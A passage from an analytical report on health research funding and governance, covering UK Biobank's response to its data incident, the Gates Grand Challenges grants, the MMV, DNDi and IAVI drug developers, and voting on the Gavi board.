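The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted all of them on 1 June. The main one is to stop participants' records from leaving the platform by checking what researchers take out. Staff will probably check by hand at first, with an automatic system due in early 2027. UK Biobank must also track down the copies that researchers downloaded in earlier years and audit whether the researchers have deleted them. It will set up a security team, commission an outside review of its systems, re-examine how it approves researchers, and study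 how easily someone could identify participants from the data. A standing committee of the board must hear of any future incident within 24 hours.

Some of this had happened by the time the report appeared. The standing committee existed, and UK Biobank had written to every participant. Britain's data protection regulator was investigating whether someone outside the charity had committed an offence. The platform, which about 3,000 researchers used each month, closed in April at the government's request and was still shut in June. UK Biobank will reopen it only once the checks are in place.

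The committee was not fully independent, because its members were partly reviewing arrangements they had helped to oversee. Its chair also led the board's committees on audit and on information governance, and its other members included the heads of the access and ethics committees. The committee did bring in an outside risk expert.

### Whether the funders had left security to the charity

Wellcome and the MRC had largely left security to UK Biobank, but Wellcome paid £30 million to develop the platform, and both founders strongly supported the 2024 rule that made it the default. The MRC's director of policy, ethics and governance had joined UK Biobank's board that April, according to a UKRI register of interests (2025). Wellcome, the MRC or the director could have pressed for a check on downloads before the platform became the main route to the data.

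The requirement that did the most to bring in such a check came from NHS England, which runs the health service in England. It was preparing to supply participants' records from their family doctors. In 2025 UK Biobank agreed with NHS England and the government that researchers would not get these records until a system was in place to screen what left the platform. Work on that system had therefore begun before the incident. But the agreement covered only the new records, so the hospital and genetic data already on the platform stayed available without a check. NHS England could insist because it controlled records that UK Biobank badly wanted. The founders had similar leverage through their grants, but this did not lead to the same condition for the existing data.

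The founders had also given up one source of outside scrutiny. In 2006 they set up an Ethics and Governance Council, which UK Biobank describes as an independent guardian that monitored the project and reported publicly on it. They later replaced it with a committee that advises the board. Under the terms of reference from UK Biobank (2018), the board is responsible for managing and operating the project, and Wellcome and the MRC are asked to review how the charity reports to them. The old council dealt with ethics rather than computer security and might well have missed the gap, but it could have raised concerns in public without going through the charity's board.

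The funders with seats on the board did not get early warning either. The board includes representatives of five funders: the two founders, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. The full board learned of the listings on 21 April, a week after the first email and a day after the charity told the science minister. The new 24-hour rule should shorten that delay, but none of the nine recommendations gives the funders a new duty to check security themselves.

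### The Health Data Research Service

A year before the data appeared for sale, the government and Wellcome announced a larger joint project, the Health Data Research Service, to give researchers a single, secure point of access to NHS and other health data. The government committed up to £500 million and Wellcome £100 million.

Wellcome starts from a weaker position here than it did at UK Biobank. It is paying a sixth of the total, whereas it once matched the MRC's contribution, and the public side also controls most of the records that make the service valuable. If Wellcome wants a lasting say over security or the terms on which companies use the data, it will need to secure those rights in the founding agreement, as it did in UK Biobank's articles.

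## Grand Challenges in Global Health

Grand Challenges in Global Health was a programme of large research grants aimed at the diseases of poor countries. Bill Gates announced it at Davos in January 2003 with $200 million from the Gates Foundation. By June 2005 three funders had committed $481.6 million, 93% of it from the foundation. The NIH contributed none of this money but helped to choose the grants. As the dominant donor, the foundation largely decided for itself how much control to share, unlike at UK Biobank, where the charity's articles gave the founders equal powers.

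### Why the money went to a charity

The $200 million went to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity separate from the NIH itself. Congress authorised it to raise private money for programmes that support the NIH's mission. Under the plan in the Gates Foundation's *$200 Million Grant to Accelerate Research on "Grand Challenges" in Global Health* (2003), the FNIH would run the programme, while the NIH would give scientific advice and look for related work that the government could suitably fund, such as follow-up grants.

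The Gates Foundation gave no reason for this route in its announcement, but the practical advantages are fairly clear. An international board could choose the recipients without making a federal agency answer to Congress for its choices. Private money also fell outside the Bayh-Dole Act, so the funders were freer to set their own terms on patents and access. The young foundation still got help from NIH scientists.

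### From 1,048 suggestions to 43 grants

A scientific board of 20 people from 13 countries set the priorities, chaired by Harold Varmus, who had directed the NIH during the race with Celera. On 1 May 2003 the board asked scientists everywhere for ideas, and by 20 July it had 1,048 submissions, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner, Zerhouni and colleagues, 2003). An executive committee of three merged the best of the overlapping ideas. The full board then met for two days in August, heard at least two members present each candidate challenge, and decided by consensus.

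A grand challenge had to identify a specific scientific or technical obstacle whose removal would help solve an important health problem in poor countries. "Malnutrition" was too broad, but "prepare vaccines that do not require refrigeration" qualified. This definition ruled out training scientists and building laboratories in poor countries, as well as exploratory research that builds a new field. It also favoured infectious diseases, because scientists already knew what caused them and could say more precisely what stood in the way of a cure or vaccine. In October the board published 14 challenges, none of them about a single disease.

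The FNIH then invited proposals from universities, charities and companies in any country. A grant could be worth up to $20 million over at most five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Fourteen Grand Challenges in Global Health Announced in $200 Million Initiative* (2003). The Gates Foundation's *Announcement to Awards* describes the rest of the process:

1. Researchers in 75 countries sent more than 1,500 letters of intent.
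2. After a first review, about 405 teams received invitations to write full proposals.
3. Seven panels, with more than 150 technical experts between them, judged each team's approach, qualifications and management.
4. The board's executive committee, together with staff from the FNIH and the Gates Foundation, used the panels' comments to recommend which proposals should go forward to negotiation.

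The Gates Foundation added $250 million in May 2005 to fund more of the good proposals. The next month the programme offered 43 grants worth $436.6 million, according to the foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects* (2005). That is about $10 million each, so the original $200 million would have paid for roughly 20. Fewer than 3% of the letters of intent led to an offer. The total soon grew to 45 grants worth $458 million, according to the foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Grants Awarded* (2005).

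### Shares of the money and of the decisions

Wellcome and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a government agency, joined after the board had chosen the challenges.

| Organisation | Contribution | Share of total | Seats on the first board of 20 | Seats on the executive committee of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | $450.0m | 93.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Wellcome | $27.1m | 5.6% | 0 | 0 |
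| Canadian Institutes of Health Research | $4.5m | 0.9% | 0 | 0 |
| NIH | – | – | 3 | 1 |

Varmus, who by then ran a cancer centre in New York, held the third seat on the executive committee. The heads of Wellcome and the Canadian agency had joined the full board by June 2005. Each organisation had one seat, although the Canadian agency paid a sixth as much as Wellcome. The Gates Foundation's *Scientific Board*, a list of members from 2003 to 2010, lists neither organisation on the executive committee.

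Gates's share of the seats was far smaller than its share of the money. But its staff took part in the final recommendations, and it was the only funder that could double the number of grants by giving more. If it had withdrawn, the other two funders' contributions would have covered about three grants of average size.

After the joint selection, each of the four organisations managed some of the grants. The FNIH managed $200 million of the Gates money, according to Grand Challenges in Global Health's *Background on the Initiative and Research Projects*. Its grants included $8.7 million offered to a Canadian team working on drug-resistant infections (UBC 2005). Gates, Wellcome and the Canadian agency presumably managed the grants they paid for themselves. Some projects would receive the full sum only if they reached research milestones, so the managers could stop paying for work that stalled.

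The teams also had to draw up "global access plans" for getting affordable products to the people who needed them most. The funders wanted products that were cheap to make, easy to distribute and simple to use, but the grant announcement set no maximum price or common licensing terms. An access plan matters only if somebody finishes the product, which usually takes a company or a non-profit developer such as the Medicines for Malaria Venture.

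### Was the NIH too close?

Susan Fitzpatrick, in *Keep Philanthropic Funding Distinct*, praised the size and purpose of the gift but argued that private money should stay separate from the NIH's decision-making. A foundation is most useful when it backs people and ideas that the government has passed over. If the government's research leaders help pick the grants, the foundation may fund more of what they already favour.

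Richard Klausner, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health programme, disputed that the initiative relied on NIH leadership. He pointed out in *Foundations and Research Decisions* that an independent board would make all the grant decisions, and that only two or three of its 20 members belonged to the NIH.

He was right about the full board. But the executive committee and the two foundations' staff made the final recommendations. That committee consisted of the NIH's director, a former NIH director and Klausner himself. The board was also less independent of Gates than his reply suggests.

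It is harder to tell whether the NIH's presence made the choices more conventional. In *Grand Challenges in Global Health Media Briefing*, the agency's director, Elias Zerhouni, said that the projects took risks others had avoided and drew in scientists who would not otherwise have worked on global health. He was praising a programme he had helped to run, though the grants did go to some prominent newcomers to the field. He also credited the FNIH with ensuring that the programme complemented the NIH's own research. That reduces duplication but also means that the NIH's plans influenced where Gates's money went.

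### The objection to technical fixes

In *The Lancet* in March 2005, Anne-Emanuelle Birn, a public health scholar at the University of Toronto, objected to the challenges themselves, arguing that the programme treated health as the product of technical inventions and ignored poverty, politics and weak health services. Vaccines that need no refrigeration would help villages without electricity, but supplying electricity instead would also keep food fresh and let children study after dark. A vaccine against diarrhoea might make clean water seem less urgent. Existing measures could prevent about two-thirds of child deaths, so a shortage of inventions was not the main problem.

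Birn's historical evidence was weaker than her argument about existing measures. She cited Uruguay, where infant deaths stayed level for almost four decades despite many health measures, and fell steeply only after the government introduced family allowances in 1943. The timing suggests that the allowances helped, but evidence from one country is not enough to establish that they caused the fall. The Gates Foundation was also helping to pay for vaccine delivery through Gavi, so it was not relying on new inventions alone. Her objection is strongest as a claim about priorities. The board had deliberately excluded health services and poverty, so nobody in the programme was responsible for whether a successful invention would suit the places that needed it.

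Researchers had good ideas for vaccines that could survive without refrigeration, but the Gates Foundation largely dropped the effort because Africa's whole vaccine distribution system already relied on refrigerators. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’* reported this in 2014, on the programme's tenth anniversary.

### Ten years later

Two years into the five-year grants, most teams had met or exceeded expectations, according to *Memorandum from Harold Varmus* (2007). But at the anniversary meeting, Gates used the word "naive" four times to describe himself and his foundation. By then the foundation had put $1 billion into Grand Challenges, including a later programme of small grants, and no project had yet contributed significantly to saving lives.

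Both assessments can be true, because a team can meet every laboratory milestone and still be more than a decade away from a usable product. Gates said he had underestimated both the science and the difficulty of introducing new technology where people lacked clean water and basic medical care. The foundation thought that 20% of the original projects, or about nine of the 45, were on track to have a practical effect. Gates said he had expected about that success rate, but much sooner.

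But at the same meeting, Varmus asked whether the programme had been a success, answered "We don't know", and urged the foundation to evaluate it critically. Two years later, *Decade of Innovation* (D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis, 2016), written for the Gates Foundation, introduced essays on 14 of the original projects. The essays may be useful histories, but we can't calculate the programme's success rate from them because they leave out the other 31 projects.

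### Mosquitoes that carry Wolbachia

One of the projects Gates singled out in 2014 has since done well. Scott O'Neill, a biologist at the University of Queensland, received $6.7 million, about 1.5% of the first round, to fight dengue with a bacterium called Wolbachia. The original plan was to use it to kill *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes before they were old enough to pass on the virus. According to Wellcome, scientists found in 2009 that Wolbachia could also stop dengue from multiplying inside the mosquito. The method in use today relies on this second effect, which was not in the published summary of the grant.

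Infected females pass the bacterium to their offspring. Once enough of the local mosquitoes carry it, Wolbachia maintains itself without further releases.

A randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, found 77% fewer dengue cases and 86% fewer hospital admissions in treated areas, according to the World Mosquito Program's *WMP Wolbachia factsheet* (2024). The programme is a non-profit that grew out of this research. The trial included only people with symptoms, but many dengue infections cause few or none.

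A later trial in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, addressed that gap. Researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to receive Wolbachia mosquitoes or not. ABC News' *Scientists report strong new evidence* (2026) explains that both groups got the same pesticide spraying and other control measures. The releases covered 29 small neighbourhoods, according to SEJ's *Mosquitoes Infected With Virus-Fighting Bacteria Slash Dengue In Children* (2026). From 2020 to 2024, the researchers regularly tested the blood of almost 6,000 schoolchildren, whether or not they felt ill.

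The team presented its results in November 2026. Davis (2026), in *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment*, reports that 4% of tests were positive for mosquito-borne viruses in the treated areas, compared with 14% elsewhere. The method was 68.5% effective against dengue and 73.3% effective against chikungunya. There were too few Zika cases to judge its effect on that virus. The trial period included the worst dengue outbreak in the city's history, which makes the result more convincing than one from quieter years.

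Releasing Wolbachia mosquitoes reduces dengue but doesn't eliminate it, and one of the Brazilian researchers expects the virus to develop resistance eventually. Cost may be a more immediate limit, since Singapore plans to spend $500 million on the mosquitoes, far more than most cities with dengue could afford.

The World Mosquito Program's *Annual Reviews* reports that the method protected 16.1 million people in 15 countries by 2025. Advisers to the World Health Organization concluded in 2020 that it reduced disease, but WHO does not expect to publish formal recommendations until late 2027. In July 2026 WHO (2026) issued procedures for a pilot scheme to check the quality of modified-mosquito production.

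If WHO keeps to that date, its recommendations will come 22 years after O'Neill's first grant. A funder judging the project at the end of its five years would have had no randomised trial to go on. The Gates Foundation could keep supporting a handful of the original projects because it did not need a result by then. The project also answers part of Birn's objection, since a technical fix has prevented a great deal of illness without first requiring richer cities or better clinics. But a single success, from a project that Gates had already picked out as a favourite, is weak evidence of the value of the other 44.

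### The programmes that followed

In 2008 the Gates Foundation started Grand Challenges Explorations, which gives much smaller grants to a wider range of people. Canada, Brazil, India and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up their own programmes. They borrowed the method of publishing a problem and inviting solutions, but each controlled its own money, so no programme depended on another continuing.

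USAID concentrated on ideas that could reach people quickly. By its own estimate, a cheap antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords had saved 5,000 lives in Nepal by 2014. The first Gates grants had yet to make a large difference by then, but a gel that health workers can already use is an easier project than a new kind of vaccine. USAID's approach did not protect it from politics, and the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

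Gates and Wellcome have since tried a more equal partnership. In May 2024 they and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, announced $300 million for research in poorer countries on malnutrition, infectious disease, drug resistance and the health effects of climate change, and on how these problems interact. Each foundation promised $100 million over three years (Morgan, 2024, *How a $300M global health partnership will work*). If one left, two-thirds of the money would remain, whereas the original Grand Challenges would have kept only 7% without Gates. No government is a funding partner, so the programme does not depend on a yearly vote, but it also has no public budget to take over when the three years end.

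## Three non-profit product developers, MMV, DNDi and IAVI

Grand Challenges paid for early research and left others to turn the results into products. A *product development partnership*, or PDP, is a non-profit that does this later work, managing a portfolio of drug or vaccine projects with public and charitable money and help from companies. Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) and the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI) all began between 1996 and 2003. MMV gets roughly half its research money from the Gates Foundation, while DNDi has a rule against depending that heavily on any one funder. IAVI relied for two decades on the American aid agency, USAID, which closed in 2025.

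### Diseases that companies leave alone

In the late 1990s, doctors still treated sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, with an arsenic-based drug that killed about one in 20 patients. They used it because the disease is almost always fatal without treatment. A safer drug existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit, according to *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026).

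Companies recover the cost of research through sales, so a patent helps them only if buyers can afford the price it allows. Governments can pay for the research instead, but they mostly pay their own scientists. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* reports that high-income countries spent $71 billion on global health research between 2007 and 2023, and that about 90% of it went to institutions at home. Universities are good at finding promising compounds, but few can run a large trial in rural Congo, take a drug through regulators and arrange for a factory to make it.

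### How a PDP works

A project starts with a *target product profile*, a written specification of what the product must do, for whom and at what cost. A profile for sleeping sickness might require tablets that work both early in the disease and after the parasite has reached the brain, survive tropical heat, and are safe enough for a village clinic to hand out. A compound that cures patients but needs a hospital drip would not meet this profile. PDPs involve leaders from the affected countries in defining products, according to the World Health Summit's *Shaping the Global Health Architecture and Ending Diseases of Poverty*, which gives the PDPs' own account.

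The PDP then backs several candidates at once, because most will fail. If each has an independent 20% chance of becoming a product, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five candidates (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% with ten.

Regular stop-or-go reviews make this affordable. If early tests cost $2 million per candidate and patient trials cost $20 million, taking all ten candidates through both stages would cost $220 million. Stopping seven after the early tests cuts the total to $80 million, although the reviewers may stop one that would have worked. Drug companies hold similar reviews but also consider how much profit a product will make.

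PDPs usually have no factories and few laboratories. Companies contribute compounds, chemists and manufacturing, and may in return keep the right to sell the product in richer countries. DNDi has screened compounds that companies had ignored or dropped because they were unlikely to make much profit. Before development starts, it negotiates access terms such as open licences or freedom for generic manufacturers to make the drug without expensive royalties, according to Health Policy Watch's *Non-profit R&D can successfully bring new treatments for neglected diseases to market*. Negotiating early helps because a company gives up little by promising low prices for a compound it has shelved. Once a trial has succeeded, the same promise costs the company more and the PDP has less to bargain with.

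Banerji and Pecoul, writing about DNDi's patent policy, describe this approach as pragmatic, since it involves accepting that patents exist and bargaining over their use. Governments may soon have to bargain similarly. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, requires its members to develop policies on access conditions for the pandemic research they fund. In *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), DNDi offers its own contract terms as a model.

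### MMV and a malaria tablet for children

MMV started in November 1999 with $4 million, mostly from governments and the World Bank, according to Devex's *Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV)*. Five months later the Gates Foundation gave it $25 million over five years, and in 2005 another $137 million. A more recent grant, listed in the Gates Foundation's *MMV Medicines for Malaria Venture* (2024), provides $180 million over 59 months, or about $37 million a year.

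In 2023 PDPs received roughly $300 million for research on neglected diseases, and MMV got 22% of it, according to G-FINDER survey figures in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). At that level of income, about $66 million, the latest Gates grant alone would cover more than half of MMV's research. The foundation provided a much smaller share of all malaria research funding, 24% in 2024, according to The Star's *Top funders for malaria related research and development globally* (2025).

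The first medicine MMV helped bring to market was a children's version of Coartem, a malaria drug made by the Swiss company Novartis. Coartem already worked well, but parents had to crush the bitter tablets for small children, who might spit out part of the dose. Novartis and MMV developed a sweet version that dissolves in water and tested it against crushed tablets in 899 children in five African countries. After 28 days, the cure rate was 97.8% with the new version, about the same as the 98.5% with crushed tablets.

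The Swiss regulator approved it in 2008, according to MMV's *25 years of developing antimalarials 1999-present*. Novartis then supplied it to public buyers without seeking a profit, and aid programmes paid for much of it. In 2025 the regulator approved another version, for babies weighing less than 5 kg, who until then had received doses designed for older children.

By 2026 MMV had brought forward 19 medicines, which had treated or protected 1.48 billion people, according to GARDP (2026). GARDP is a product development partnership for antibiotics that issued a joint statement with MMV and DNDi. The 19 medicines include reformulated drugs as well as new compounds, so the count is a better measure of MMV's reach than of how often it has discovered something new.

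### DNDi and sleeping sickness

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, founded DNDi in 2003 with a WHO research programme and public research institutions in Brazil, France, India, Kenya and Malaysia, according to DNDi's *Briefing note for the 79th Session of the World Health Assembly* (2026). MSF's doctors had been treating patients with the old drugs, and some of the institutions were in countries where the diseases were common, so the founders knew what patients needed. But most of the money had to come from elsewhere. MSF has provided €99 million since 2003, about a tenth of DNDi's total funding.

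DNDi found its first new drug for sleeping sickness, fexinidazole, among compounds that a German company had abandoned in the 1980s, and developed it with the French company Sanofi. The main trial compared fexinidazole with the standard treatment, which required infusions in hospital, in 394 patients with late-stage disease. After eighteen months, treatment had succeeded in 91% of those who took fexinidazole and 98% of those who had the infusions, a gap within the limit the researchers had set in advance. Many patients could now take tablets at home for ten days.

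DNDi put the cost of development at about €55 million. American approval of the drug also brought a priority review voucher, a form of pull funding that its holder can sell or use to get a faster review of another drug. DNDi's share of the voucher was worth €39 million, according to its *2025 Financial Report* (2026). The last €28.3 million arrived in February 2025 and helped offset a fall in donations.

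The next drug, acoziborole, also developed with Sanofi, needs only one dose. Its main trial treated 208 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Guinea. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 95% of the 167 patients with late-stage disease and in all 41 of the others. The trial had no comparison group, partly because sleeping sickness had become so rare that a larger trial would have taken years to recruit enough patients. The result is therefore less certain than one from a randomised trial, although few patients with this disease would have recovered without treatment. The DRC registered the drug in June 2026.

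### IAVI and a vaccine that does not exist yet

IAVI began in 1996, and USAID started funding it in 2001. Neither IAVI nor anyone else has brought an HIV vaccine to market. The virus mutates so quickly that a vaccine has to train the immune system to make unusual antibodies that work against many strains, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

A large portfolio gives less protection against this kind of problem. The calculation for ten candidates assumed that they fail independently, but if they all depend on the same missing piece of science, they will probably fail together. MMV could improve its odds by starting from drugs that already killed the parasite.

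IAVI has still made scientific progress. In an early trial with Scripps Research, 35 of 36 vaccinated volunteers produced the rare immune cells that could eventually make the right antibodies. This is only the first of several steps, each of which may need its own vaccine. A funder that counts only licensed products would miss this progress.

Global funding for HIV vaccines was shrinking before the American aid cuts, and it fell to a record low of $671 million in 2023. Companies halved their spending after a late-stage vaccine failed in two trials, and the US Department of Defense cut its funding from $36 million in 2021 to nothing. IAVI's income rose in 2023 because the Gates Foundation gave it $24 million more, raising IAVI's share of all funding for product development partnerships to 20%. The foundation still gave IAVI less than it had in 2018.

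USAID's closure in 2025 ended more than two decades of support for IAVI. That May, the NIH also told its two large academic consortia for HIV vaccine research, at Duke University and Scripps, that it would not renew their funding. IAVI runs an antibody centre with Scripps, so the decision threatened a partner and a source of ideas. Government aid for HIV programmes in poorer countries fell by $2.1 billion, or 25%, in 2025 because the United States paid out less, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Dropped by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). Other donors that want to help must now choose between treating people who are losing care today and funding a vaccine that may be many years away.

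### Are PDPs cheaper than companies?

MMV, DNDi and GARDP say that PDPs achieve comparable results more cheaply than traditional developers, and count 79 new products from PDPs since 2010. The usual benchmark for companies is an average of $2.6 billion per approved drug, which Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated in 2016. The €55 million figure for fexinidazole is far lower, but it measures something different.

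The Tufts estimate includes the cost of failed drugs. It also includes about $1.2 billion for the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, which a charity does not have to pay. The fexinidazole figure covers one project that succeeded, and the German company had already paid to discover the compound.

DNDi's accounts allow a fairer calculation. By the end of 2025 it had spent about €890 million and delivered 14 treatments, which is roughly €63 million per treatment, including spending on failures, offices and unfinished projects. But most of the 14 are new combinations or forms of existing drugs, which are much cheaper to develop than new compounds. DNDi also leaves donated goods and services out of its accounts, so the figure excludes costs borne by partners, such as the time of any Sanofi chemists who work for free. It separately discloses only the donations that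 partners agree to declare and auditors can check.

PDPs are probably cheaper, since they pay no return to investors and can often start from compounds that others have discovered. How much cheaper is unclear. A good comparison would use similar products, price the companies' help at market rates and include failures on both sides.

The benefits are even harder to estimate. Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* reports that Policy Cures Research estimated a return of $405 for every dollar spent on neglected-disease research as a whole. That figure counts products already in use and those the researchers expect by 2040. It is a poor guide to what another dollar for a particular PDP would achieve.

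### Falling income

Funding for product development partnerships (PDPs) fell for five years in a row to a record low in 2023, less than half its 2014 level and over 60% below its 2008 peak. Total funding for neglected-disease research was almost unchanged that year, at $4.17 billion, so funders were sending a smaller share of their money through PDPs.

| Funder | Share of PDP funding in 2023 | Trend |
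|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Almost half | Up 9% in 2023 after four years of falls, then down by nearly a quarter in 2024 |
| UK government | About 13% ($40m) | Fell by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2021, then rose 55% in 2024 |
| German research ministry | About 1% ($4m) | Down from $22m in 2018 |

Anderson reports from later G-FINDER data that the foundation's funding changed to about $110 million in 2024 and Britain's to about $62 million. This narrowed the gap between them, but Britain is cutting its total aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

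The foundation's role shrank partly because it chose to fund other product developers. In 2023 it spent $775 million on neglected-disease research, the most since 2009, yet it gave PDPs almost three-quarters less than in 2008. Much of its new vaccine money went to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit developer the foundation set up, for the final trial of a tuberculosis vaccine. A PDP whose main donor can set up its own developer could lose projects as well as grants.

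### Who sets the priorities?

On paper, the PDPs choose their own projects. DNDi's board approves the annual plan and budget after considering the recommendations of an independent scientific committee, and outside scientists also review MMV's portfolio. But a PDP can pursue only projects that somebody will fund. The Global Policy Forum's *Less public funding, more private influence* (2026) criticizes governments for discussing global health reform without addressing the growing influence of private funders.

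There is a case for letting one foundation dominate MMV's funding. Gates has committed money for about five years at a time, which suits drug development better than annual aid budgets do, and MMV might never have grown so large if it had turned down some of that money. But MMV will lose Gates, its largest donor, in 2045, and no government has offered to take over, so the risk of depending on Gates grows as that date approaches.

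DNDi has limited its dependence on any one donor from the start. It lets no donor provide more than 25% of its overall budget, a limit it earlier worded as "around 25%", and it has kept to this. Britain, its largest donor, provided 19% of its income in 2025 and about a fifth of the total since 2003. Gates provided 8% in 2025 and 14% since 2003. DNDi carried on even though France, Spain and Norway, which together had given almost €44 million, gave nothing in 2025 and had promised nothing for later years. It has also changed its director, so it counts as durable.

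The limit on each donor has protected DNDi less well when several donors cut funding at once. DNDi's income fell from €57.1 million in 2024 to €48.5 million in 2025, and its spending on research and access fell by 23%. Public funding fell by €9.5 million, more than the drop in total income, while private donations rose slightly. No single government gave enough to cause this drop alone, but several were cutting their aid budgets at the same time. DNDi now lists "donor exit" first among its main risks.

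A strict limit could even make such a cut worse. Under a 25% limit, one donor can give at most a third of what the others give combined. If the others give €36 million, that donor can give up to €12 million, but if they cut back to €30 million, it can give only €10 million. A donor already at the limit would have to reduce its own gift just as DNDi was losing other funding. Britain's share in 2025 was far enough below 25% to avoid this.

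Earmarking weakens the rule in another way. Only about 35% of DNDi's income in 2025 was unrestricted. Governments left 45% of their money unrestricted, whereas foundations, companies and individuals outside the founding group left only 9%. One donor can therefore dominate a project while giving far less than 25% of DNDi's total budget. Gates paid half of the €4.9 million that DNDi spent on acoziborole in 2025, and Wellcome paid 63% of the cost of a group of new drugs for leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease. When Gates cut a grant for river blindness and related worm diseases from $8.2 million to $2 million that year, the rule did not protect those projects. A PDP that wants its board to set priorities would need to limit earmarking as well as each donor's share.

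Some funders now doubt that every PDP should survive. At a meeting in Berlin in autumn 2026, Veronika von Messling of the German research ministry called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned them not to assume that good work would guarantee them money. DNDi, MMV and GARDP had agreed in June to explore sharing staff and resources, and DNDi and MMV plan a joint team to get medicines registered faster. In DNDi's *Advancing Global Health Innovation Through Europe-Africa Collaboration* (2026), DNDi, IAVI, MMV and other PDPs also appealed to the European Union to keep funding trials in Africa. Sharing staff may save money, but it would not replace a large donor. If MMV lost the Gates grant, it would have to find about $37 million a year, about two-thirds of DNDi's income in 2025.

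## How seats and votes are shared on the Gavi board

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, is a Geneva-based pooled fund that helps poor countries buy vaccines and get them to children. Governments and the Gates Foundation pay into it, and a single board decides how to spend the money. Unlike MMV, DNDi and IAVI, which develop new products, Gavi mostly buys existing vaccines. Its funders hold fewer than a quarter of the board's votes. The Gates Foundation can keep its seat even if it stops paying, but the United States lost its seat in January 2026 after making no pledge.

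Gavi began in 2000. The Gates Foundation promised a start-up grant of $750 million over five years, which made the launch possible, according to *Ten years of the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunisation* (Lee and Harmer, 2010). In 2009 Gavi became a Swiss foundation with its own statutes. By its own count, Gavi has helped immunise more than 1.2 billion children in 78 countries.

### Who sits on the board

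The board has 28 seats but 27 votes, because the chief executive has no vote. Representatives hold 18 of the voting seats, twice as many as the nine independent members.

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation, one seat each | 4 |
| Recipient governments | 5 |
| Donor governments | 5 |
| Vaccine companies, one seat for richer countries' firms and one for developing countries' firms | 2 |
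| Civil society organisations | 1 |
| Health and research institutes | 1 |
| Independent members | 9 |
| Chief executive | 0 |

Gavi's statutes, which appear in its *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017), give only four organisations permanent seats of their own: WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation. The other 14 representative seats belong to *constituencies*, groups of governments or organisations that share a seat or block of seats. Representatives need not support decisions that conflict with the policies of the organisation that sent them. At UK Biobank, by contrast, a trustee appointed by Wellcome must put UK Biobank's interests first.

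According to Gavi (2026), independent members have no professional connection with its work and bring skills such as auditing and fundraising. The board's Governance Committee nominates them, and the board then appoints them. Under Gavi's *Governance Committee Charter*, the Gates Foundation has a reserved seat on the committee, while WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank share one. Donor governments have three seats on the committee and recipient governments have two. The foundation therefore has a say in who fills a third of the board's voting seats, in addition to its own vote.

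### What it takes to win a vote

The board first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least 14 of the 27 voting members must take part. Gavi (2018) kept this rule when it amended the statutes, and Gavi's *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) does not list it among the main changes.

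If all 27 members vote, 18 votes pass a decision and 10 block it. Suppose the board votes on replacing a cheap vaccine with a newer one that would cost recipient countries more. The five donor governments, the Gates Foundation, the two company representatives, the research institutes and all nine independent members are in favour. The five recipient governments, WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and civil society are against. The proposal passes by 18 votes to 9. If one independent member changes sides, it fails, with 17 votes for and 10 against. It also fails if that member abstains, because 17 out of 26 is just under two-thirds.

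Blocking a decision takes ten votes. Donor governments and the Gates Foundation have six between them, recipient governments have five, and the independent members, the largest group, have nine, so none of these groups can block a decision alone.

Conflicts of interest can change these numbers considerably. In December 2025 the board decided which vaccines to guarantee to every eligible country. According to the minutes (Gavi, 2025), the representatives of WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, civil society, the research institutes and both groups of companies withdrew from that vote. If every other seat was filled and everyone else voted, there were 20 votes, and seven could have blocked the decision. Donor governments and the Gates Foundation together would have needed one more vote to block it instead of four, and recipient governments two instead of five. The rule against voting on one's own interests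 gave governments and the foundation more weight, although recipient governments also had a clear interest in the result.

### How the United States lost its seat

The statutes reserve five seats for donor governments but don't specify which ones. Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the donors form five clusters, each around one "anchor donor", and work out the details among themselves. For 2026 the anchors are Britain, Germany, Japan, Norway and the European Commission. Other donors share the anchors' seats. For example, Canada's representative is the alternate to Britain's, and France and the European Commission swap the roles of member and alternate every year.

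In January, Ravelo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the American representative was no longer on the board. A Gavi spokesperson explained that donors divide their seats according to how much each has pledged for a five-year funding period, and that the United States had not yet pledged anything for the current one.

The United States had provided about 13% of Gavi's funding, roughly $300 million a year. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that it would stop, saying that Gavi had ignored vaccine safety. He gave no evidence, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. Kennedy had raised concerns about thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in multi-dose vials. Many studies have found no safety problem with it.

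At the December 2025 board meeting, one member warned that the United States would suspend its direct funding, and that Gavi would lose access to a credit line from an American government lender, unless Gavi changed the vaccines it offered. The member objected to thimerosal and raised a concern about whooping-cough vaccines. The chair of the board's programme committee replied that the evidence supported thimerosal's safety in multi-dose vials.

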